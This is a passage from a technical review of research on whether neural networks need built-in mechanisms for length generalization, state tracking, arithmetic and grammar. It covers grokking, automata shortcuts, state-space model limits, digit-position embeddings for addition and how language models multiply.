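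With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the longest length tried, 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and the AND of three bits looked up by position. The failures on brackets and addition are weak evidence about the model's ability. The bracket task required a list of every legal next token after every prefix, which makes 257 lists for 128 pairs, and the researchers suspect that this format caused the failures. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of the answers ran out of the allowed tokens and counted as wrong. The GPT-5 version they used dates from August 2025, and several developers have since released stronger models, so these failures apply to the models tested and not necessarily to the best current ones.

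### When generalization comes late

Some networks that fail a task within a fixed number of training steps learn it with more training, as in Paren's 18-bit parity task. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then generalizes abruptly. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) studies how the architecture affects this delay in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

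Four variants of the network differed only in where layer normalization acts. Averaged over five seeds, the variant that normalized just the input to the feed-forward layer generalized soonest, followed by the one that normalized the inputs to both attention and the feed-forward layer. Normalizing the attention input alone was only slightly faster than no normalization. All four variants reached similar solutions, which represent numbers as waves, but after different amounts of training.

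A feed-forward network may memorize training pairs by using the length of its input vectors as a shortcut. To test this explanation, researchers measured an unnormalized network's error during training after removing the length from those vectors. The error on training pairs rose sharply while the network was memorizing and fell as it began to generalize. Normalizing the input removes the shortcut from the start.

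Normalization in the wrong place did harm. When they applied it only to the inputs of the queries and keys, the network had not generalized after 10,000 passes through the training data. Its attention had become more concentrated, and the wave solution relies on

$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b ,$$

which takes information from both numbers. A head that attends almost wholly to one of them can't combine the two. Normalizing only the inputs to the values, on the other hand, sped generalization up considerably.

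The experiment covers one task and one layer, so the ranking of placements may not hold in a large language model. The delay also depended on training settings. Raising either the learning rate or the weight decay while holding the other constant made the networks generalize sooner.

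## Does step-by-step tracking of a changing state have to be built in?

Parity, which small transformers learn badly, is the simplest case of state tracking. State tracking means updating a record of something's current condition while reading a series of changes to it. Readers do this when coins change hands in a story, and programmers do it when they work out by hand what a few lines of code will do. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2, then swaps x with y, y with z, and x with y again. The values go from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2), then (1, 2, 0), and finally (2, 1, 0).

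Write $x_t$ for the change at step $t$ and a dot for "followed by". The state after $t$ steps is

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\cdot x_t = x_1\cdot x_2\cdots x_t ,$$

so tracking a state amounts to composing all the changes so far. The order of the changes can matter, as it does with the swaps, but their grouping never does.

### Two ways to compute one parity

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare parity to a light switch that starts off. A 1 flips the switch and a 0 leaves it alone. Over the string 1011 the switch goes on, stays on, goes off and goes on again, so the string has an odd number of 1s. Each update depends only on the previous state and the current bit, so four cases cover a string of any length. A recurrent network is designed to update its state in this way.

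The other way is to combine all the bits at once. The string has three ones, and three is odd. An attention head can count the ones in one step, and a feed-forward network can then turn the count into "odd" or "even". This takes one layer instead of four updates. But the feed-forward network has to give the right answer for every count that can occur, so it must be larger for longer strings.

### Shortcuts in place of steps

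A transformer could imitate the switch by doing one update per layer, but it would then need 100 layers for a string of 100 bits. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that far fewer layers are enough. An automaton is a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads tokens. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

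"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This shortcut extends the pairing method for five cups, with each position storing what a stretch of tokens would do to every possible state. Many automata have shortcuts of constant depth, because they break down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that tokens can reset. The only automata without constant-depth shortcuts are those that contain a problem like the five cups, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ.

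Some shortcuts need even fewer layers. One example is tracking a robot that moves left or right along a corridor as instructed and stays put when a wall blocks it. A two-layer transformer can compute the robot's position by finding the last time it was at either end and adding up the moves since then, since no wall can have blocked them. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in trained networks that detected the walls this way.

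To see whether training finds shortcuts, they trained GPT-2-style transformers of one to sixteen layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, including the one for five cups, some network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. Automata in which the order of tokens matters needed deeper networks. The labels gave the state after every token, not just the last, and the reported accuracy is the best of 20 runs, both of which favoured success. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they continued.

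These solutions fail when the test data change. Random strings of 100 bits nearly always contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that counts gets almost no training on strings with 80. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of ones in the test strings, the transformers' accuracy on parity fell, while an LSTM's stayed perfect. The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the positions during training, so that training covered every position number needed at test time, improved the results but did not make them perfect, and unfamiliar counts remained a problem.

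A shortcut can compute the answer exactly and efficiently at the lengths it was built for. But a partial version that is correct only for the counts in the training data also fits that data.

### What language models do inside

Right answers alone don't show which method a network uses. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia language models on lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then examined the models' internal vectors. They used probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to read quantities such as the current arrangement from these vectors. They also used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on one input into a run on another to identify which ones the answer depends on.

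If a model simulated the changes step by step, each layer would get one change further along the list. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of this. Some models instead used the pairing method, with each layer summarizing a stretch of the list about twice as long as the layer before. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used pairing to identify the correct one among those left.

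Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on lists up to about the length they were trained on, then failed abruptly. The models that relied on pairing alone usually handled longer lists than the others and learned faster. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Training a model on parity first pushed it toward the method that starts with odd or even, even if it had already been trained on ordinary text. The traces fit these two methods but don't prove that the models carry them out exactly, and it isn't known whether language models use them when they read a story.

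### What the missing recurrence costs in examples

Failure on longer inputs would matter little if training could cover every length that comes up in use. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples that takes. The main task was adding a sequence of numbers modulo $m$, with $m$ from 2 (parity) to 100 and sequences of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers. They also tested composing rearrangements of five objects.

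Each task came with three forms of supervision. For the sequence 2 1 0 3 4, the running totals modulo 5 are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. With outcome supervision, the network gets only the final 0 as its label. With a chain of thought, it reads the whole sequence and then writes out the five totals, and can read each one back before writing the next. In the aligned format, it gives the current total at every token as it reads, without reading back its earlier answers.

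For each combination, they searched for the smallest training set from which the network learned to do the task almost perfectly on unseen sequences from the same distribution. A training set counted as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded, with five random seeds for each of three learning rates. The study took more than 200,000 training runs. The transformer had six layers, and the two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a dense state-space model, had one each. The state-space model updates its state by multiplying it by a full matrix that depends on the current token. The table gives the number of examples each network needed to learn parity when every string had 30 bits.

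| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | 309 | 70 |
| Chain of thought | 20 | 8,600 | not learned |
| Total at every token | 1,200 | 2 | 1 |

When only the final answer was supervised, the LSTM learned from 309 strings, while the transformer failed with 16 million. The search began with the largest training set and stopped if training failed there, and no run lasted more than 250,000 steps. It could therefore miss a case like Paren's, in which more data kept a transformer from learning within a fixed number of steps. Recurrence was not always enough, since the LSTM failed to learn addition modulo 5 on sequences of 20 numbers from final answers alone.

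With a chain of thought, the transformer needed 20 examples, while the LSTM needed 8,600. To write the next total, the transformer only has to look up the last total and the next input bit. The LSTM starts writing after it has read the whole string, so its state must still hold all 30 bits. Labeling each token with the total so far suits the LSTM because it can update its state and output the total immediately, and each string then supplies 30 labels.

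Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether learning one length helps with another. Let $N_n^*$ be the number of examples needed to learn sequences of length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}^*$ the number needed by one network that learns every length from 2 to $L$. The sharing factor is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*} .$$

If the joint network reuses one update rule at all lengths, it needs far fewer examples than the separate networks combined, and $\kappa$ is well above 1. If it learns each length from scratch, $\kappa$ is about 1.

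For addition modulo 5 with lengths 2 to 10, the transformer's sharing factor with a chain of thought was 0.28, meaning that nine separate transformers, one for each length, together needed 28% as many examples as one transformer trained on all nine lengths. In the main experiments, the transformer needed 33 examples for length 5, 30 for length 10, and about 1,100 for a mixture of lengths 2 to 10.

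Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity. The varying distance to the input token probably contributes as well, though they did not isolate its effect. As in copying, the input token for each running total is about $n$ places back, so the distance is fixed only if all the sequences have the same length.

The recurrent networks had sharing factors well above 1 with final answers only and with totals at every token, but only about 1 with a chain of thought. Mamba, a state-space model with a more restricted update, had results closer to the transformer's. The pattern was the same for rearrangements of five objects and for transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, which use rotary position embeddings. High sharing factors were associated with success on sequences twice as long as those in training.

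Ebrahimi and colleagues call the recurrent network's advantage an "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof. A recurrent network can base its next output only on its latest state, so it has to update that state as each token arrives. A transformer can instead recompute the answer from the whole input at every step. They suggest that data needs that grow with input length may help explain why language models do worse in long contexts, but they didn't test this. They studied a limited set of models on synthetic tasks and leave open whether the results carry over to running code, long interaction histories or robots.

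### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

The LSTM's trouble with chains of thought reflects a general weakness of recurrent networks, the fixed size of their state. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, consider the task of reading $n$ tokens and then outputting the one at position $i$, where $i$ is given only at the end. They prove that a recurrent network will fail at this task on long enough sequences if its memory grows more slowly than $n$. To succeed, its state after reading the tokens must contain the whole sequence, because anyone given that state could finish the run for each $i$ and recover every token.

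A chain of thought doesn't help a recurrent network here, because the network computes every token it writes from the same state. A constant-size transformer can solve the task in a single pass with one lookup by position. The theorem's limit on how far back a recurrent network can reach grows in proportion to the size of the network's state, so the theorem doesn't rule out accurate recall over short contexts.

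The same weakness affects tasks that don't look like lookups. Wen and colleagues trained Mamba and transformers to decide whether a graph, given as a list of connections, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins each pair of points. Neither learned the task without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew from 16 points to 64.

Copying is the simplest example of the gap. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy long random strings using an induction head that matches the last $n$ letters instead of only the last one. The copy can fail only if the same run of $n$ letters occurs twice. In a string of $L$ random letters from an alphabet of $D$, the probability of this is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is under 1% for 300 letters, an alphabet of 26 and runs of five. A network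 with a fixed-size state must store the string itself in that state, which takes about 4.7 bits per letter.

In experiments on copying strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best network with a fixed-size state, and the LSTM did not learn to copy at that length. The recurrent networks had enough capacity, since a string of 300 letters takes about 1,400 bits and a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000, but they didn't learn to use it efficiently. All the networks learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters, but on longer ones the recurrent networks' accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' declined gradually.

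Jelassi and colleagues also tested pretrained models by asking for a number from a phone book given in the prompt. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba had lower average prediction error on ordinary text, the usual measure of a language model.

### Which state-space models track state

State-space models were meant to combine the recurrent network's state with the transformer's speed in training. Their update multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector:

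$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t) .$$

Two such updates in a row combine into one update of the same form, so a computer can merge them in pairs instead of going through the tokens one at a time. LSTM updates don't combine this way. The matrix $A$ mostly determines what a state-space model can track.

S4, an early state-space model, uses the same matrix for every token. Mamba lets the matrix depend on the token but keeps it diagonal, so that each number in the state has its own multiplier, and it restricts the multipliers to values between 0 and 1. Merrill and colleagues prove that both models, like transformers, fall within TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither model can track five cups through sequences of every length.

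Mamba can't even track parity at every length, because its multipliers can't be negative and so can't flip the state's sign. Changing their range to include −1 solves this. If each 1 multiplies the state by −1 and each 0 multiplies it by 1, a state that starts at 1 becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1 as the model reads 1011. Addition modulo 60 needs complex multipliers, which rotate the state around a circle, here by 6° for each unit added. AUSSM, a diagonal model from 2025, has such multipliers.

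At finite precision, no diagonal layer can track changes whose order matters. Its multipliers lose the order of the tokens because ordinary numbers give the same product in any order. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the added vector $b$ doesn't remove this limit, even though it makes the result depend on order (doubling a number and then adding one differs from adding one and then doubling). A multiplier smaller than 1 in size makes the effect of earlier tokens fade, one larger than 1 makes the state grow without bound, and rotations around different centres can make the state drift steadily.

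They trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 60 tokens, then recorded the longest length, up to 1,000 tokens, at which accuracy stayed above 90%. "Failed" means that this length was below 100 tokens.

| One-layer network | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 60 | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | multipliers from 0 to 1 | failed | failed | failed |
| Negative Mamba | multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1,000 | failed | failed |
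| AUSSM | rotations | 1,000 | 240 | failed |
| Plain recurrent network | nonlinear | 1,000 | failed | 1,000 |

Nothing in principle stops the plain recurrent network from adding modulo 60, so its failure there comes from training.

Diagonal models can track more when their layers are stacked. For three objects, one layer can keep a sign that flips with every swap, while another keeps an angle. Rotating the objects changes the angle by 120° if the sign is positive and by −120° if it is negative, so swapping then rotating gives a different state from rotating then swapping. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that $k$ diagonal layers can track exactly those systems of reversible changes that break down into $k$ stages within which order doesn't matter. No number of layers is enough for five objects, and this proof doesn't depend on the conjecture about TC0 and NC1.

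The two-layer models nevertheless failed to learn the rearrangement of three objects. When AUSSM's training started close to the handwritten solution, it learned the task and succeeded on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. So the architecture can represent the solution, but training from ordinary random weights didn't find it.

A full matrix that depends on the token removes the limit. A $5\times5$ table of zeros and ones can represent any rearrangement of five cups, and multiplying two tables performs one rearrangement after the other. Merrill and colleagues gave S4 such a matrix and trained it on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. One layer was enough at every length they tried, as it was for a plain recurrent network. Transformers, standard S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, though S4 and Mamba never needed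 more than the transformer.

Updating the state with a full matrix takes more computation than a diagonal update. For a state of 256 numbers, a diagonal update has 256 multipliers, while a full matrix has 65,536 entries. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) describes the computation needed for unrestricted matrices as prohibitive and uses matrices that are mostly zeros as a compromise. It also cites studies that link better state tracking with better prediction of code and mathematical text.

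### Remedies

The best-supported way to get a transformer to track a changing state is to have it write the state down. A transformer that couldn't learn 30-bit parity from 16 million examples learned it from 20 when the steps were written out. Written steps don't ensure that the method works on longer inputs, though. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests at twice the trained length, transformers scored at chance even with a chain of thought. This failure is unsurprising because their GPT-2 design uses a learned position table, and training never reaches the rows for later positions. When Liu and colleagues combined written steps with a bias toward recent tokens, their transformers learned the step-by-step solution and kept using it on longer strings.

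Another remedy is to run the same layers repeatedly, so the number of passes can grow with the input. If each pass did one round of pairing, the distance a position has to look back would double with each pass, so the shared layers would also have to track the round. If each pass did a single update, the rule would stay the same, but a thousand changes would need a thousand passes. Merrill and colleagues' results support looping only indirectly. They show that longer sequences need more depth, but not that training finds a layer that keeps working when repeated.

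Hybrid models combine recurrent layers, which can update a state, with attention layers, which can look things up. Wen and colleagues prove that a recurrent network with a single transformer layer at the end can use a chain of thought to solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. They prove the same for a recurrent network that can search its own context with text patterns. In their graph experiment, all the models performed almost perfectly once they could write search queries and read the results.

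Hybrids have also done well at a larger scale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares Olmo 3, a transformer language model with seven billion weights, to a largely similar model in which recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet replace the sliding-window attention. The hybrid did better on standard evaluations during and after pretraining and improved faster with scale. The paper also proves that hybrids can express tasks, such as running code, that neither transformers nor linear recurrent networks can express alone, and it argues that this greater expressivity explains the faster improvement. But the evaluations measure general ability, so they don't show that better state tracking produced the gain.

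## Does exact arithmetic need a mechanism of its own?

Adding two numbers on paper is an easy case of state tracking, because only a carry of 0 or 1 passes from one column to the next. Writing one number above the other also lines up the units, tens and hundreds. A transformer reads the numbers in a single row and has to find the matching digits, and much of the research on arithmetic deals with that step.

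### A sum as a row of tokens

If every digit is a token, the sum 653 + 249 = 902 takes up eleven positions.

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 2 | 4 | 9 | = | 9 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The model writes the answer's hundreds digit from the equals sign at position 8. It must look up the 6 that starts the first number, seven places back, and the 2 that starts the second, three places back. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers, the lookups for the leading digits reach 21 and 10 places back. Ordinary position numbers don't show which digits are hundreds, and the distances change with the length of either number. They also change when the answer has an extra digit, as in 653 + 449 = 1102, where the leading 1 moves every later lookup by one place.

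A model that writes the highest digit first must also work out all the carries before it starts. In this example, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. Changing the last 9 to a 6 changes the answer from 902 to 899. The first digit of an answer can therefore depend on every digit of the question.

### Reversed digits, zeros and hints

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer, so that the text reads 653 + 249 = 209. The model then writes the units first and doesn't have to look ahead to work out carries. To write the hundreds digit, it adds 6 and 2 and has to determine whether the tens column produced a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, and the model has just written 0 for that column, so the column must have received a carry and produced another. However long the numbers are, the model needs only the two digits of the current column, the two of the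 previous column and the latest answer digit. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that reversing the answer improves accuracy and reduces the number of examples needed.

Padding with zeros makes the numbers equally long. With the answer also padded and then reversed, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. The distances now change only with the length of the longer number. Cho and colleagues trained models on reversed and padded sums, some with no positional encoding and others with a learned position table that started at a random row. Neither kind generalized well to longer sums.

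Index hints put the alignment into the text. With hints, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2, where each letter marks a column. To fill in column c, the model finds the earlier c's and reads the digits after them, the kind of lookup an induction head performs. The hints double the length of the text, and the results are unreliable. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes hint experiments by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024) in which models had to train on sums of up to 40 digits to reach 100 digits. Depending on the random seed, their accuracy ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

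Writing out the intermediate steps splits a long sum into additions of two numbers, the last total and the next number. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), the models write the running total after each number with its digits reversed, so 57 + 48 + 96 produces 750, 501 and 102 (057, 105 and 201 reversed). The training sums had up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. Models with no positional encoding and models with FIRE, the learned function of distance that Li and colleagues proposed, failed completely on sums of 13 numbers of 13 digits. Each step was simple, but the models still had to find the right digits to add.

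### Labels for place value

McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a second position embedding, called an Abacus embedding, that encodes its position within its number. They reversed the operands as well as the answer.

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | 2 | = | 2 | 0 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

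A model at the token labelled 1 has to write the digit labelled 2, and the digits it must add are also labelled 2. The digits it needs are always one label ahead, however long the numbers are, and transformers can generalize a fixed offset like this to longer inputs. Each label selects a row of a learned table, so sums longer than those in training would normally use untrained rows. McLeish and colleagues avoided this by starting the labels of each training batch at a random number from 1 to 100.

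Cho and colleagues independently developed a similar method, position coupling. They reversed only the answer and let its labels count downwards, so that digits of equal place value still share a label. A one-layer model with four attention heads kept its median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 70 digits after training on up to 10, 135 after training on up to 20, and 200, the longest test in that series, after training on up to 30. Six layers did slightly worse than one to five, perhaps because a larger network can learn more shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths. They also proved that one layer with two heads is enough to add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the width of the model's vectors.

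For sums of many numbers, Cho and colleagues combined written-out working with two labels per token, one for a digit's place value and one for the number it belongs to. This combination succeeded where written-out working alone failed.

Looped layers build in a more general mechanism, the repeated use of the same step. McLeish and colleagues ran a block of eight layers twice and fed the original input back in at every layer, which removed most of the errors that remained with Abacus labels. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) let the number of loops vary with the problem. On tasks with a known step-by-step solution, their models learned rules that worked well on longer inputs.

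| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | up to 30 digits | 200 digits | median above 95% |
| Abacus labels (McLeish and colleagues) | up to 20 digits | longer sums, up to 100 digits | 92.9% |
| Abacus labels with looped layers (McLeish and colleagues) | up to 20 digits | longer sums, up to 100 digits | 99.1% |
| Running totals with two labels (Cho and colleagues) | up to 10 numbers of 10 digits | up to 30 numbers of 30 digits | median at least 90% |

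### Why multiplication is harder

Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of two numbers, counted from the units, which have index 0. Long multiplication computes a total $t_k$ for each column, writes its last digit $c_k$ and carries the rest:

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{t_k}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408.

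When two numbers are added, each column holds two digits. Multiplying two four-digit numbers produces sixteen digit products, with four in the fullest column. The carries are also larger. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gives the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column adds up to 170 and passes on 17. The carry can no longer be read off the last written digit, because that digit determines the incoming carry only up to a multiple of ten.

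Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training, a model with two layers and four heads and one with twelve layers and eight heads both got under 1% of products right. The smaller model learned the ones, tens and highest digits, and eventually the hundreds digit, but never the four digits between the hundreds and the highest.

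The same small architecture reached 100% with implicit chain of thought, in which the training examples at first include the written-out working. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remain.

Bai and colleagues then traced how the successful model multiplies and found an arrangement of attention heads that the failed model lacked. Heads in the first layer each attend to one digit from each number and store the combination at the current position. Heads in the second layer collect the combinations that the next answer digit requires. For example, for the hundreds digit, they read from the positions of $b_0$ and $b_2$, where the first layer has stored the pairs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$.

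In a further test, Bai and colleagues kept ordinary training but also required two second-layer heads to predict the column total $t_k$, and accuracy rose to 99%. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, but the usual training signal didn't lead to it. The researchers acknowledge that their fix suits only this task.

Multiplication is harder when the numbers are longer than those in training. McLeish and colleagues reached near-perfect accuracy on products of numbers with up to 15 digits, but only within the training range. Cho and colleagues gave each token three labels and trained models to write out their working on numbers of up to 10 digits. These models reached a median accuracy of at least 78.55% when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15.

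Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the real obstacle to learning multiplication is laying out the digits as a row of tokens. Wei laid the products of all pairs of binary digits out on a grid and trained a network of 321 weights to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. Repeating this rule moves the products diagonally into one column, where the carries travel upwards one cell at a time. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors on test numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids. The result shows that the rule is simple given a suitable layout, but Wei supplied that layout, the restriction to neighbours, the rounding to whole numbers and the correct intermediate grids for training.

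### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from text with none of these aids. Bolton and colleagues review several studies of how they do it. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that models represent numbers partly as waves, with slow waves for approximate size and fast ones for remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models arrange numbers on a helix and showed that they use it when they add. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token.

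Waves suit addition because adding numbers becomes adding angles. On a dial where each unit turns the hand by 36°, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. They add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, prove that a network multiplying numbers in this form must in effect recover their digits, multiply those and convert the result back.

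*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a bag of heuristics. Many neurons each respond to a narrow pattern, such as results in a certain range or containing certain digits, and raise the probability of answers that fit. Suppose one group of neurons favours answers between 280 and 310 and another favours answers ending in 94. Neither group alone determines the answer to 226 + 68, but both raise the probability of 294. This is compatible with the wave-based account, since a slow wave can supply a range and a fast one a last digit. The study mainly examined Llama models on short problems that they answered in one pass, so it provides little evidence about long sums.

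On long sums, the errors of large models closely resemble those of small transformers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models, all released by 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without code execution, accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Many errors were misalignments, where the model shifts one number by a few places, or close carry errors, where it gets the carry wrong in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. Together, these two kinds accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's.

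GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Errors on close carries occurred roughly independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so even a 1% error rate would make 18% of 100-digit sums wrong.

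### One structure for one task

The fixes that work best on small transformers encode what the designer already knows about the answer. Place-value labels, for example, mark which digits belong together. McLeish and colleagues found that the labels also help with subtraction, but their results on sorting were mixed. After training on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits, the model with Abacus labels reached 69% accuracy on longer numbers, compared with 55% for FIRE, but only 10% on longer lists, compared with 21% for FIRE. The labels mark a digit's place within its number, which doesn't help the model find the number's place in a list. McLeish and colleagues did not test the labels on ordinary language.

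A 2026 challenge run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos aims to find the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Two coding agents began with networks of 6,080 and 1,644 weights. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent later designed a network with five weights that got all 10,010 test sums right. Its positional encoding repeats every eleven positions, the length of ten digits and a sign, so digits with the same place value line up. This alignment would fail for eleven-digit numbers.

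In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu (2026) concedes that such a design may be overfitted to addition. Liu also argues that other problems, including the motion of planets, have similar local structure, and that a general model could contain both short convolutions and attention. Building in both would be a weaker assumption than labelling place value, and useful for more problems.

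### Written working, calculators and code

The practical objection to special mechanisms is that a language model can write out its working or use a calculator instead. Both methods work on any arithmetic problem and require no change to the architecture.

Small models still do badly at multiplication when they answer at once. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues gave five open models 16,991 multiplication problems, with room for little more than the answer. The best, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right. The larger Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right overall and 26.5% on products of two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 92.7% of the time. The models from other families showed no such pattern.

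Models multiply much more accurately when they write out their working. In October 2025, Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all of them compared and sorted numbers perfectly, and they added well. On multiplication, no model without extended reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how many leading digits were correct. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that some commercial models had used hidden tools.

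Newer models are better at multiplication. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) used an informal test of seven multiplications, each repeated five times. In a June 2026 update, it reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved the nine-digit case in May 2025, but the expected answer in that run contained a rounding error, so the comparison is imperfect.

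Written working is also less reliable on unfamiliar versions of a task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested arithmetic in base 7, where the rules are the same but the multiplication table is different. The model R1-14B solved 14% of six-digit multiplications on the first attempt and 84% when it had 32 attempts, though identifying the correct attempt requires a way to check the answers.

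With a calculator or code tool, the model writes a short program containing the two numbers, separate software runs it, and the model copies the result into its answer. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate on long sums than any model without it. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

Kreitner and colleagues call both reasoning chains and tools "crutches". A tool call takes time, and the model can't use its result within the same pass. They propose instead to encode each number as one token whose vector contains the 64 bits that computers use to store it. Small language models trained from scratch with this encoding learned addition, multiplication and division almost perfectly, without getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Nobody has yet shown this in a large model. The encoding was worse than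 separate digits for computing averages, probably because writing the answer digit by digit lets a model spread the calculation over several passes.

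## Does grammar have to be built in?

Language models learn to write grammatical sentences when trained on enough text, even though nobody builds rules of grammar into them the way McLeish and colleagues built in place value. It is less clear whether transformers have a bias toward the kinds of rules that human languages use, or whether the text contains so many examples that they need no such bias. Linguists have debated the same question about children since the 1960s, and most experiments on transformers use the linguists' favourite test case, the formation of English questions.

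### The poverty of the stimulus

To turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, English speakers move an auxiliary verb such as "does" or "can" to the front. A learner could explain this with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause, or with a linear rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For most sentences the two rules give the same question. These examples come from McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*

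| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The zebra does chuckle. | Does the zebra chuckle? | Does the zebra chuckle? |
| Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

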